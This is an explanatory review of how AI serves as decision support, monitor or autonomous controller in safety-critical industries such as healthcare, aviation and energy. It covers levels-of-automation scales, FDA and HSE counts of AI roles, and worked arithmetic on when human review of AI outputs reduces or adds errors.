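# AI as decision support, monitor or autonomous controller in safety-critical industries

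## Three roles for AI and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) has three main roles in industries where failure can kill people. It can advise a person who then decides. It can monitor a patient, a machine or an industrial process and raise an alert when something looks wrong. It can also act without waiting for anyone's approval. Bad advice mostly does harm when somebody follows it. A monitor does harm by missing an event or by raising so many false alerts that staff stop responding. A bad automatic action does harm unless somebody steps in.

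*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on how people work with AI in industries where safety is critical. It defines a safety-critical industry as one in which failure can cause death, serious injury, or major damage to the environment or property. Its examples include construction, healthcare, energy, aviation and space. It defines an AI-enabled system as any system that contains or relies on at least one AI component, a definition taken from DNV, the risk-assessment company where three of the four authors worked. This definition is broad enough to include a hospital ventilator that uses a learned model for just one of its alarms.

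There is no settled definition of what makes a component AI. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) quotes the OECD's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards given objectives, with varying degrees of autonomy. Much ordinary industrial equipment would fit that definition, so it helps to use "conventional automation" for automatic equipment that follows programmed rules and has not learned from data. An autopilot that holds an altitude by fixed equations is conventional automation, while a model that has learned from thousands of past flights to predict a hard landing is AI.

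### The roles

In decision support, AI gives a person an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. Many researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) describes a tool that classifies a picture of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at the picture and the classification, then makes the diagnosis. Bach and colleagues give the example of a pilot who uses AI to find the best route. A grid operator would also be using decision support if an AI system forecast tomorrow's wind power and suggested how many gas plants to keep ready.

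An AI monitor continuously watches a process, machine or person and raises an alert when it detects a problem. One of van Kolfschooten's examples is a wearable or implanted heart sensor whose software detects irregular rhythms and sends the relevant data to the patient's cardiologist. An airline could similarly monitor its engines with a model that has learned their normal vibration and temperature patterns and alerts the maintenance crew when an engine departs from them. A power company could do the same for its wind turbine bearings.

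In autonomous control, the AI's output takes effect without a person approving it first. Insulin pumps show how this differs from older automation. Van Kolfschooten describes automated systems without AI in which patients must enter what they eat and how much they exercise so the system can work out the dose. An AI version would add data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and hand gestures, learn the patient's habits and deliver insulin accordingly. She wrote in 2024 that full automation was not yet entirely possible.

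In aviation, an autonomous controller could be learned software that steers a drone around an obstacle before any pilot could react. In energy, it could be a system that has learned from a gas turbine's operating data and resets the fuel valves while the turbine runs. Even if someone is watching and ready to press a stop button, this is still autonomous control because the system acts without waiting for that person.

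### What happens if the person does nothing?

A practical way to tell the three roles apart is to ask what happens if the person responsible walks away from the screen. This is a better guide than the product's name, since a seller can call almost anything an "assistant". Under decision support, no decision is made, and a lesion, for example, stays undiagnosed. Under monitoring, the process continues with the alert unanswered, so a patient's heart keeps beating irregularly. Under autonomous control, the AI's action takes effect, so the patient receives the insulin whether or not the dose is right.

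This test identifies the default but doesn't measure how much the machine influences people. Niehaus and colleagues at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety analysed a large survey of German workers and found that in a substantial part of automation, machines made the decisions and workers followed their instructions. The survey wasn't limited to AI systems, but the pattern easily carries over to them. If such a worker does nothing, nothing happens, so the machine counts as decision support, but it would be odd to say that the worker is in charge. Bach and colleagues make a similar point about clinicians, who are free to reject a recommendation but find it very hard not to be influenced by it once they have seen it.

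### Two scales from engineering

Engineers were sorting machines by their independence long before the current wave of AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Human divers were working near their limits, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could handle one-off jobs down there alone, so the useful designs lay somewhere in between. Sheridan and Verplank laid out the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. Their original table runs to three pages, and later writers usually reproduce a condensed version, which goes roughly like this (the right-hand column adds the test of the absent person):

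| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
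| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

Decision support ends at level 5 and autonomous control begins at level 6. The two levels can look almost identical on a screen, with one suggested action and one button. At level 5, the system acts only if the operator presses the button to approve the action. At level 6, it acts unless the operator presses the button to stop it, so an operator who spends half a minute on something else has let the action go ahead.

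This scale ranks machines by who chooses and who acts, so it has no obvious place for monitoring. A heart monitor, for example, neither chooses nor acts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine has a level for each function rather than a single level overall.

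The review *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) shows how this works in practice. When a patient enters hospital, staff have to establish which medicines the patient takes. Gathering the medication history is acquiring information, finding discrepancies is analysing it, and deciding what to do about each one is selecting a decision. Carrying out the decision might mean updating the medication list or telling the care team. A hospital could automate the gathering almost completely and leave a pharmacist to make the decisions and carry them out.

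The three roles fit onto this model fairly well:

- Monitoring automates acquiring and analysing, and to a high degree, since nobody else may be looking.
- Decision support automates analysis and often part of the selection, but a person finishes selecting and decides whether anything follows.
- Autonomous control runs straight from selecting to carrying out, with no stop for approval in between.

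A surgical robot that makes a cut the surgeon has planned and approved automates only the execution, so it isn't an autonomous controller in this sense. It would be one if it also located the tumour and chose where to cut.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether these popular scales predict much about how people perform in complex workplaces, and whether they give useful guidance to designers of highly automated systems. This is a serious criticism of the scales as predictors but a less serious one of the scales as a vocabulary, and people keep making new ones. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) has one level for software that marks up an X-ray and a higher one for software that recommends a treatment, and the European aviation regulator has its own AI levels.

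### Borderline cases

Some software reorders a radiologist's worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. It analyses each scan as it arrives and moves those with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, but the software controls the order autonomously, because nobody approves the new order before the radiologist opens the next scan. If the software misses a haemorrhage, other patients' scans move ahead of it, and the patient waits longer than in a first-come queue. A version that only puts a coloured flag beside the patient's name, without changing the order, is decision support.

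An alarm that also recommends a treatment combines two roles. Suppose that software watches the patients on a ward for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that each alert includes a proposed antibiotic and dose. The software is a monitor when it raises the alert and decision support when it proposes the treatment. If nobody responds, the patient gets no drug. If the software could start the drip by itself, the second role would become autonomous control. The two parts can fail separately, since a correct alarm can come with the wrong dose. A hospital that checks only how often the alarms are right will therefore miss errors in the recommended treatments.

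The hardest case is software that issues a diagnosis no clinician reviews. American medicine had to settle how to describe this for a mundane reason, which is that insurers pay for services by code. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain the three categories that the American Medical Association added to its billing codes in January 2022:

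- Assistive software detects something that a physician might have missed, such as a suspicious spot on a scan, and leaves the analysis and interpretation to the physician.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures, for example by estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and the physician interprets the result.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reports a conclusion without a physician's involvement. The standard example is an eye examination for diabetic damage to the retina.

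Assistive and augmentative software both count as decision support under the absent-person test, at least when a physician uses them to make a diagnosis. The billing term "autonomous" covers more than autonomous control. Frank and colleagues divide it into three levels. At the lowest, the software interprets the data and offers options, but nothing happens if the physician is not there to act on them. At the middle level, the software starts a course of action but gives an alert and a chance to override it. At the highest, the software starts a course of action and the physician must take the initiative to stop it.

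In the eye examination, the software's role depends on the result. If it finds no serious disease, the patient goes home, and the software's output has taken full effect without anyone checking it. If it finds disease, someone still has to arrange an appointment with an eye specialist, and the patient has to attend it and be examined again. The software therefore controls the diagnosis but not the treatment, and nobody is in a position to catch a false all-clear.

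### One product, several roles

van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows the original image to a professional only when the case is borderline. For the clear cases this is autonomous control, and for the borderline ones it's decision support. The hospital or the manufacturer decides how uncertain a case must be to count as borderline. Widen that band and most images go to a person; narrow it and hardly any do. The model stays the same while its role changes for thousands of patients.

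Workplaces can also change an AI system's role without changing its settings. In one of the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, pathologists had a map of an AI model's predictions that its developers meant for assessing the model. The pathologists used it to find areas to examine more closely and to double-check their own diagnoses, which turned an evaluation tool into decision support. Bach and colleagues conclude that a single system may have several roles, depending on the situation, and that in practice roles lie on a continuum between full human agency and full AI agency. A product's label can therefore become wrong after purchase if people start using the product differently.

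### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe the person's position instead of the machine's. When a human is in the loop, the action waits for that person's choice or approval, as it does up to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can step in. At level 6, for example, the person has a limited time to veto the action. Writers use both phrases loosely, and being in the loop doesn't guarantee much power. Niehaus and colleagues want designs that keep people both in the loop and in control.

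The on-the-loop job, in which a person supervises an automated system, is older than AI. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation over the previous 15 years had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". AI monitoring reverses these roles, so the software watches while the person acts.

Oversight is the wider term and covers all the ways people check, correct, override or stop an AI-enabled system. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A stop button alone would not meet this definition, because someone must also be watching the system and be able to judge whether its output is right.

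### Some terms for accuracy and error

Four statistical terms come up wherever people measure alerts or diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people, or normal situations, that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is how common the condition is in the group under test. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on the other three:

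PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its 1,080 alerts are correct (its positive predictive value). If the same system checks 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% are ill, it flags 1,800 ill patients and 800 healthy ones, and about 69% of its alerts are correct. Monitors tend to be closer to the first case because they run all the time on people and machines that are mostly fine, whereas a doctor who asks for a second opinion usually already has some reason for suspicion.

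Four more terms describe what can happen to the people who work with these systems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system misses, despite contrary evidence. Vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant ones. Deskilling means that people who regularly use automation lose skill at doing the work without it.

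## Counts of AI roles in reviews, device registers and industry surveys

Bach and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted decision-making is the most common role for AI in safety-critical industries. "Most common" could mean that researchers study advisory systems more than other kinds, that regulators authorise more of them, that hospitals and companies have more of them installed, or that they affect more lives. A role could easily rank first on one of these measures and last on another. The evidence is decent for research and authorisations, limited for installations and very poor for effects on lives.

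### Most studied

Bach and colleagues searched four research databases for empirical, peer-reviewed papers published in English between January 2011 and April 2023, and found 640 records. They removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining 144 papers in full. They rejected 120 of those, for example because a paper had no concrete AI system, had nothing to do with a safety-critical industry or involved no users. The remaining 24 studies were all from 2019 or later, and half were from the US and China.

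The review sorts the 24 systems by how much authority the AI has over decisions. AI-assisted decision-making (16 studies) is decision support. In collaborative AI (four studies), the person and the machine have roughly equal authority, as when a driver and an automated car pass control back and forth. Human-controlled AI (two studies) cannot function without a person's supervision. Emotional AI (two studies) responds to users' feelings, and both examples are social robots for patients. The review has no category for monitoring or autonomous control, so neither could have come out as the most common role.

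The roles and the industries appear in separate tables, and the prose summary of who used the advisory systems adds up to 18 for 16 systems. Matching the two tables study by study gives this:

| Role | Healthcare | Other industries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decision-making | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Collaborative AI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-controlled AI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
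| Total | 17 | 7 | 24 |

Healthcare accounts for 15 of the 16 advisory systems. If the 16 advisory labels were assigned at random among the 24 studies, 15 or more would fall on healthcare studies about once in 760 tries. Collaborative AI is the most common role outside healthcare, with four of the seven studies, but seven studies (three on cars, two on construction, one on nuclear energy and one filed under space) are too few to support a ranking. Bach and colleagues warn that the dominance of healthcare may have skewed their findings.

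Even the overall figure is imprecise. Advisory systems accounted for 16 out of 24 (67%), but the 95% confidence interval for their share of this kind of research runs from about 47% to 82%. That interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and the search was probably also more likely to find some kinds of system than others.

The main reason is that every study had to involve people who would use the system themselves. An advisory tool can't do anything without such a person, and it is cheap to test because a researcher needs little more than a few pathologists and a stack of slides. An autonomous controller may have no user in this sense. Software that adjusts a gas turbine's fuel valves has an owner and perhaps a supervisor who checks it occasionally, but engineers would normally test it on the turbine or a simulation, without recruiting anyone. People use a monitor mainly when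 its alarm goes off, so if the event is rare, a researcher could wait months for enough alarms to study.

The search terms have the same effect. A paper had to contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and a word such as "interaction", "collaboration" or "teaming". None of the required words refers to alarms, monitoring or control. Engineers who put a neural network into a control loop may well call it adaptive control and never mention teamwork, and a paper on hospital alarms may cover only alerts and response times.

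The seven studies from outside healthcare look quite different after sorting by what happens if the person does nothing:

| System | Role in Bach and colleagues | Role by the absent-person test |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system for highway work zones | AI-assisted decision-making | Monitoring |
| Robot that passes control between an operator and AI | Collaborative AI | Autonomous control, with takeover |
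| Automated car that explains why the driver must take over | Collaborative AI | Autonomous control, with takeover |
| Automated car with a model that estimates the driver's trust | Collaborative AI | Autonomous control for the car; closest to monitoring for the trust model |
| Car that the driver and the automation steer together | Collaborative AI | Autonomous control, shared with the driver |
| Swarm of small rescue drones | Human-controlled AI | Autonomous control within the operator's instructions |
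| Chatbot that trains construction workers to notice hazards | Human-controlled AI | None of the three |

The highway system uses a neural network to detect and classify approaching vehicles from a distance, so that it can warn the maintenance crew in time. It is a monitor because it warns of a danger that remains if the worker ignores the warning. Bach and colleagues presumably classed it as decision support because the worker decides whether to move, but the same reasoning would make a smoke alarm decision support. Reclassifying the highway system leaves no decision support systems among the seven.

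The drones are harder to classify. They organise themselves in the air, which takes some work off the operator, but the operator still directs the mission. Bach and colleagues therefore classify the AI as having very little decision-making authority. That is reasonable for the mission as a whole, but less so for each drone's movements, which nobody approves.

Some of the healthcare labels are also debatable. The review counts a chatbot for people with burnout as decision support, although it talks to users directly and no clinician approves its replies. One of the two social robots helps people with Parkinson's disease to sort their medicines, a more dangerous job than the label "emotional AI" suggests. If the 15 advisory healthcare systems keep their label, the sample contains 15 decision-support systems, five autonomous controllers, one monitor and three systems that don't fit well. Decision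 support is still the most common role by a wide margin, but only because of the healthcare systems.

Most of these systems were prototypes. Bach and colleagues rated them on the technology readiness scale, which runs from level 1 (basic principles observed) to level 9 (proven in operation). They assigned the levels themselves because none of the 24 papers gave one, and they chose the lower level when in doubt. No system reached level 9, and four reached level 8 (complete and qualified). Sixteen were at level 3 or 4, meaning a proof of concept or a technology validated only in a laboratory. Of the 16 advisory systems, 12 were at level 3 or 4 and only two were at level 8: a calculator that recommends how much blood to transfuse and a chatbot for self-diagnosis. The finding therefore mostly reflects what researchers like to build and test.

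The studies were also small, and half had 14 participants or fewer. Sixteen of the 24 measured only what Bach and colleagues call subjective outcomes, such as trust, preferences and perceived workload. Seven added objective measures such as accuracy or time taken, and one measured only eye movements.

Participants' own reports are not always reliable. In the drone study, 40 people found a physical control interface more demanding than a digital one, but their heart-rate variability showed no extra load. Objective results also conflict. Pathologists worked 35% more efficiently with one AI tool, while pathologists using another were 1 minute 17 seconds slower because they had to interpret and verify its output.

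Bach and colleagues also identified seven factors that affect how well people and AI work together: the users' characteristics, their attitudes, their expectations, the interface, the AI's output, its explanations and the way people use the system. The list doesn't include how long or how often people have used the system, probably because most research covers a single session or a short period. These studies therefore don't show how radiologists, for example, will respond to an advisory tool after two years.

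### Most authorised

A manufacturer needs permission to sell a medical device whether or not anyone has studied its users, so registers of authorised devices are not limited, as the review was, to systems whose users have been studied. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives that permission and publishes a list of AI-enabled devices. But such a register covers only medicine, where decision support was already the most common role.

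*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) sorts 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023 into three levels of autonomy. An assistive device gives information or a decision that the user must confirm or approve. An autonomous-information device supplies something the clinician can use directly, such as a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. An autonomous-decision device supplies the answer to the clinical task itself. The same three levels also fit an earlier group of 49 machine-learning devices, with authorisations up to February 2020:

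| Level of autonomy | 49 devices to February 2020 | 104 devices, May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 23 (47%) | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 12 (24%) | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 14 (29%) | 21% |

Assistive and autonomous-information devices both count as decision support here, because a clinician still makes the decision. Together they make up 71% of the earlier group and 79% of the later one. The share of devices making autonomous decisions fell from 29% to 21%, but chance alone could produce a fall of about that size in groups this small, so the figures don't establish a trend. The later group may also be incomplete. Its 104 devices over two years are probably well short of the total, since *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 406 authorisations for the three years from 2020 to 2022.

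The term "autonomous decision" overstates what most of these devices do. In the earlier group, the category consists mainly of triage software, which flags urgent scans for a radiologist to read sooner. It also includes the automatic eye examination for diabetic damage. A triage error usually delays a patient's care, while a false all-clear in the eye examination may go unnoticed until the next screening.

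Very few of the 49 devices perform a physical action. One captures an ultrasound image automatically when the quality is good enough. Another controls the shutter that shapes an X-ray beam during live imaging, which reduces radiation exposure for patients and staff. Neither treats patients, and the only device in the group that deals with treatment recommends changes and leaves them to the clinician.

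In this scheme, 35 of the 49 devices help with diagnosis, 10 with triage and only one with monitoring patients over time. Triage software resembles monitoring in that it checks every scan as it arrives and raises alerts, but it does not track individual patients. The count for monitoring is therefore either one or 11, depending on whether triage is included.

The levels also depend heavily on how manufacturers describe their products. In the earlier group, software that measures structures on a scan appears as both assistive and autonomous information. It tends to be classed as assistive if the official description stresses that a clinician must verify the result, and as autonomous information if there is no such statement. A manufacturer could therefore change a device's level by adding the statement, without changing the software, and a busy clinician might still not check the result.

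*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of 1,016 authorisations. The team found that quantitative image analysis is the most common application, although its share has declined recently. According to *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the authorisations run to 20 December 2024. Each device has an FDA product code, and for each code the team worked out whether all its devices must have the same classification or could differ. For instance, every device under the code for radiological triage and notification software analyses images and performs triage.

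This taxonomy is useful for identifying what kind of data the AI handles, but less useful for separating the three roles. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which applies the taxonomy to intensive care, divides its clinical functions into assessment and intervention, and includes both diagnosis and monitoring under assessment. A program that measures a tumour once and one that monitors a heartbeat all night would both count as assessment, although they require very different things of the staff.

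*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorts 1,357 American listings and 125 Australian ones by function. In the US, 57.5% interpret images or signals and 28.0% belong to "clinical decision support and prediction". The second figure is a poor measure of decision support because the category holds the devices whose main output is a risk score, alert, notification or prediction. Many of these are closer to monitors, and most of what a doctor would call a second opinion is in the image and signal category.

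The figures by medical specialty put a rough upper limit on the share of devices that monitor patients. Radiology accounts for 76.5% of the American listings, and a scan is normally a one-off examination, so almost all software that continuously monitors a patient must be in the other 23.5%. That remainder also includes many one-off tests, so patient monitors are probably well under a quarter of the list. In Australia, radiology's share is lower, at 60.8%, and devices for measurement and treatment planning make up a larger share, but 125 listings are too few for much of a comparison.

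Some authorised AI has no role in a decision. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* includes noise reduction in scanners among the authorised applications. The radiologist gets a cleaner image but no recommendation or alert, though an error in the noise reduction could still hide an abnormality.

The size of the list depends on the date and on what is counted. Rowe and colleagues found 1,357 listings on 5 January 2026. Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March and found 1,430 with decisions up to the end of 2025, presumably because the FDA adds entries some time after its decisions. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives a later total of 1,614. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list, gives the same figure for the 4 September 2026 update and quotes the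 FDA's warning that the list is "not a comprehensive resource".

These are also counts of listings, and a new version of an existing product can get its own listing. When Rowe and colleagues merged repeat listings of the same product, the count fell from 1,357 to 1,063. The two groups of devices rated for autonomy contain 153 devices in total, equivalent to less than a tenth of the current list, and the more recent group ends in April 2023. Decision support is probably still the most common role among authorised medical devices, but its exact share today is unknown.

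### Most installed

Lee and Youn point out that a device authorised for sale has not necessarily been adopted. A device with one entry on the FDA's list might be running in a thousand hospitals or in none. To find out which role is most common in practice, a researcher would have to ask the organisations that use AI.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), collected 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). Some came from HSE staff, who knew of them through their own work and industry contacts. Another 150 came from an anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024, mostly through LinkedIn. The researchers discarded 47 entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists.

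Their database has a field for the type of output, with seven options: prediction, classification, optimisation, anomaly detection, decision support, autonomous control and content generation. This is close to the question of roles, and it's a pity that the published results give no totals for it. The totals are by area of application:

| Area of application | Share of 247 uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
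| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | Driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, process control |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Checking for protective equipment, detecting tired drivers |
| Maintenance systems | 3.6% | Looking for signs that a machine is about to fail |
| Other | 33.2% | Descriptions that matched none of the above |

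These areas correspond only loosely to the three roles. Occupational monitoring and maintenance fall mostly under monitoring. Control of plant or equipment is closest to autonomous control. It includes, for example, a system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is in the danger zone, but it also includes analysis of process data, which may only advise an engineer. Health and safety management is mainly paperwork that a person can check before anyone relies on it, so it is fairly weak decision support.

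Of the 165 uses not classed as "other", about 39% are in health and safety management, 32% in control and 30% in the two monitoring areas (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). This split is far more even than in Bach and colleagues' review, where 16 out of 24 fell into one category, and autonomous control is no longer rare. In manufacturing, most of the reported uses were control of plant and equipment.

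The comparison is suggestive at best. Chambers and colleagues say that their respondents were self-selected and not representative. A safety manager who drafts documents with a chatbot is probably more likely to answer a LinkedIn survey about AI and safety than an engineer who looks after a kiln. The survey also gave hazard detection, risk prediction, training simulations and health monitoring as examples of AI applications. None of these is control, so respondents may have been less likely to think of control uses.

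The sorting is also rough. A language model assigned each free-text description to the category with the closest description, or to "other" if none was close enough. In a sample of 100 entries, it chose the correct broad area (as listed above) 84% of the time, and many of the errors involved entries that described several uses.

A second, more detailed sorting gives different results. It classes 25.1% of all uses as generating health and safety documents, 5.3% as training material and 3.2% as analysing incidents. These three categories all belong to health and safety management and total 33.6%, but the first sorting put only 25.9% of uses in that broad area.

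In the computer-vision category, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "don't know". If some respondents can't say whether their camera system contains a neural network, others with the same system may not have reported it as AI at all. Learned software inside a machine is easier to overlook than a chatbot someone uses every day, so a survey like this could miss a good deal of autonomous control.

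Timing explains another part of the difference. Bach and colleagues stopped searching in April 2023, only months after chatbots based on large language models became popular. By late 2024, generating safety documents was the largest single use in the HSE's detailed sorting. Medicine has moved in another direction, since The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. (Doctors can still use a general chatbot, which won't appear on a list of medical devices.)

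Aviation, electricity grids and nuclear power barely appear in any of these counts. The FDA's list covers only medicine. The HSE's sectors include utilities and offshore energy but not aviation or nuclear power, and the published totals don't separate grid operators from other utilities. Bach and colleagues include one nuclear study, an experiment in which ten operators drove robots, and none from aviation or the grid. A claim that decision support is the most common role "in safety-critical industries" therefore rests on almost no information about some of the most obvious ones.

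### Most consequential

A count treats every system as equal. The blood calculator and the burnout chatbot each add one to Bach and colleagues' total, and an update to a scanner's software adds one to the FDA's list, exactly as a new heart monitor does. To compare consequences, one would have to know how often each system produces an output, how often it is wrong, how often somebody catches the error, and how much damage the remaining errors do:

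Expected harm = outputs × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

In a hypothetical example, an advisory tool makes 100,000 recommendations a year and an autonomous system takes 20,000 actions, with 5% of each wrong. Doctors catch 90% of the advisory tool's errors, leaving 500 uncaught. Nobody checks the autonomous system's actions, so all 1,000 of its errors go uncaught, twice as many from a fifth of the outputs. If doctors caught only half of the advisory tool's errors, 2,500 would go uncaught, more than the autonomous system's 1,000.

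Outputs can also accumulate quickly when no person has to approve them. An insulin controller that adjusted the dose every five minutes would make 288 adjustments a day for each patient, while a program that reads mammograms may produce one result per patient every year or two. Most of the insulin adjustments would be tiny and easy to correct later, so comparing the two systems requires the harm per error as well as the number of errors.

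One organisation in the HSE's database uses GPT-4 to produce safety documents, has managers analyse them and keeps the model away from high-risk operations. If that is typical, drafting documents would be the most common use of AI and one of the least harmful. But it may not be typical, and if a risk assessment omits a hazard, someone could be hurt long after it was written.

Regulators' risk classes are a crude measure of consequence. Rowe and colleagues found that 98.8% of the American listings are in the moderate-risk class and 16 (1.2%) are in the high-risk class. With nearly all listings in one class, the classes can't show whether advice, monitoring or control matters more. Australian devices are spread more widely, with 18.4% in the lowest class, but only one is in the highest.

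Data on patient outcomes would be much better, but little exists. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a *PLOS Digital Health* report that found registered prospective trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. Most of the authorised devices reached the market because they were substantially equivalent to an existing product, which doesn't establish that either one improves patient outcomes.

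The people who can judge a system are often not the people it can harm. On the highway they are the same, because the worker who gets the warning is also the one the lorry might hit, and can judge false alarms from experience. Bach and colleagues point out that in healthcare the direct user is usually a clinician, while the consequences fall on a patient who may never see the system. The 24 studies in their review relied mostly on users' opinions.

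## What theory predicts about errors and oversight in each role

People who check an AI system catch some of its errors, but they also add their own by overturning correct outputs. For decision support, simple arithmetic shows when checking does more good than harm. For monitoring, the arithmetic is about how many alerts are false, and for autonomous control, whether anyone has time to step in. The worked examples use invented numbers unless they name a study.

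### Decision support: errors caught and errors added

Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases. The person who reviews its answers corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share *o* of the right ones. The final errors are the wrong answers that the person missed plus the right answers that the person spoiled:

Joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The AI alone would have an error rate of *e*, so review helps only if

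ec > (1 − e)o

If the AI gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong (e = 5%) and the reviewer corrects half of those errors (c = 50%), 25 of the 50 errors remain. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 right answers, that adds 19 errors, and the joint error rate is 4.4%, slightly below the AI's 5%. If the reviewer overturns 5% of the right answers, the joint error rate is 7.25%, and the organisation would have made fewer mistakes without the review. The break-even point is an overturn rate of about 2.6%.

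Review gets harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer overturns more than about one right answer in 200. Even a reviewer who caught every error would add more than they removed if they overturned slightly more than 1% of the right answers.

The model assumes that each case has one right answer, that the person reviews every output, that *c* and *o* stay constant, and that all errors do equal harm. The last assumption can easily be relaxed. If correcting an AI error prevents *k* times as much harm as a wrong overturn causes, review reduces harm when *kec* > (1 − *e*)*o*. In the example with *o* = 5%, this is true when *k* exceeds 1.9. A hospital could therefore sensibly keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy if the reviewer catches cancers the AI missed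 and their wrong overturns mostly lead to unnecessary second scans.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a theorem about when a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. It consists of two inequalities. One rearranges into the condition above, and the other requires the advice to fix more of the person's own mistakes than it causes. They also counted right and wrong decisions in seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. Their counts give these rates:

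| Dataset | AI alone wrong (e) | AI errors corrected (c) | Right outputs overturned (o) | Clinicians alone wrong | Clinicians with AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 23.7% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30.0% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 40.7% | 33.6% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 11.8% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 16.5% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 27.0% | 22.1% |
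| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 19.2% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 22.3% | 19.7% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 17.4% | 15.8% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 23.1% | 19.8% |

In all seven datasets, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but in four of them the AI alone would have done better than both. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". But the table has at least as much evidence of the opposite mistake, overruling the AI when it is right. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors, a much higher share than the colorectal endoscopists, who did beat their AI. The radiologists did worse than their AI because they also overturned a fifth of its correct outputs.

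The AI was simulated in five of the seven datasets, and the X-ray study used only 12 images, so its large gain needs replication. These systems were also wrong far more often than the 5% in the first example. If their error rate fell to 5% while *c* and *o* stayed the same, review would do more harm than good in all seven. Clinicians would probably overturn fewer outputs from a better system, but they might also search less carefully for its errors. A hospital therefore can't safely apply *c* and *o* from a study of a poor system to a good one.

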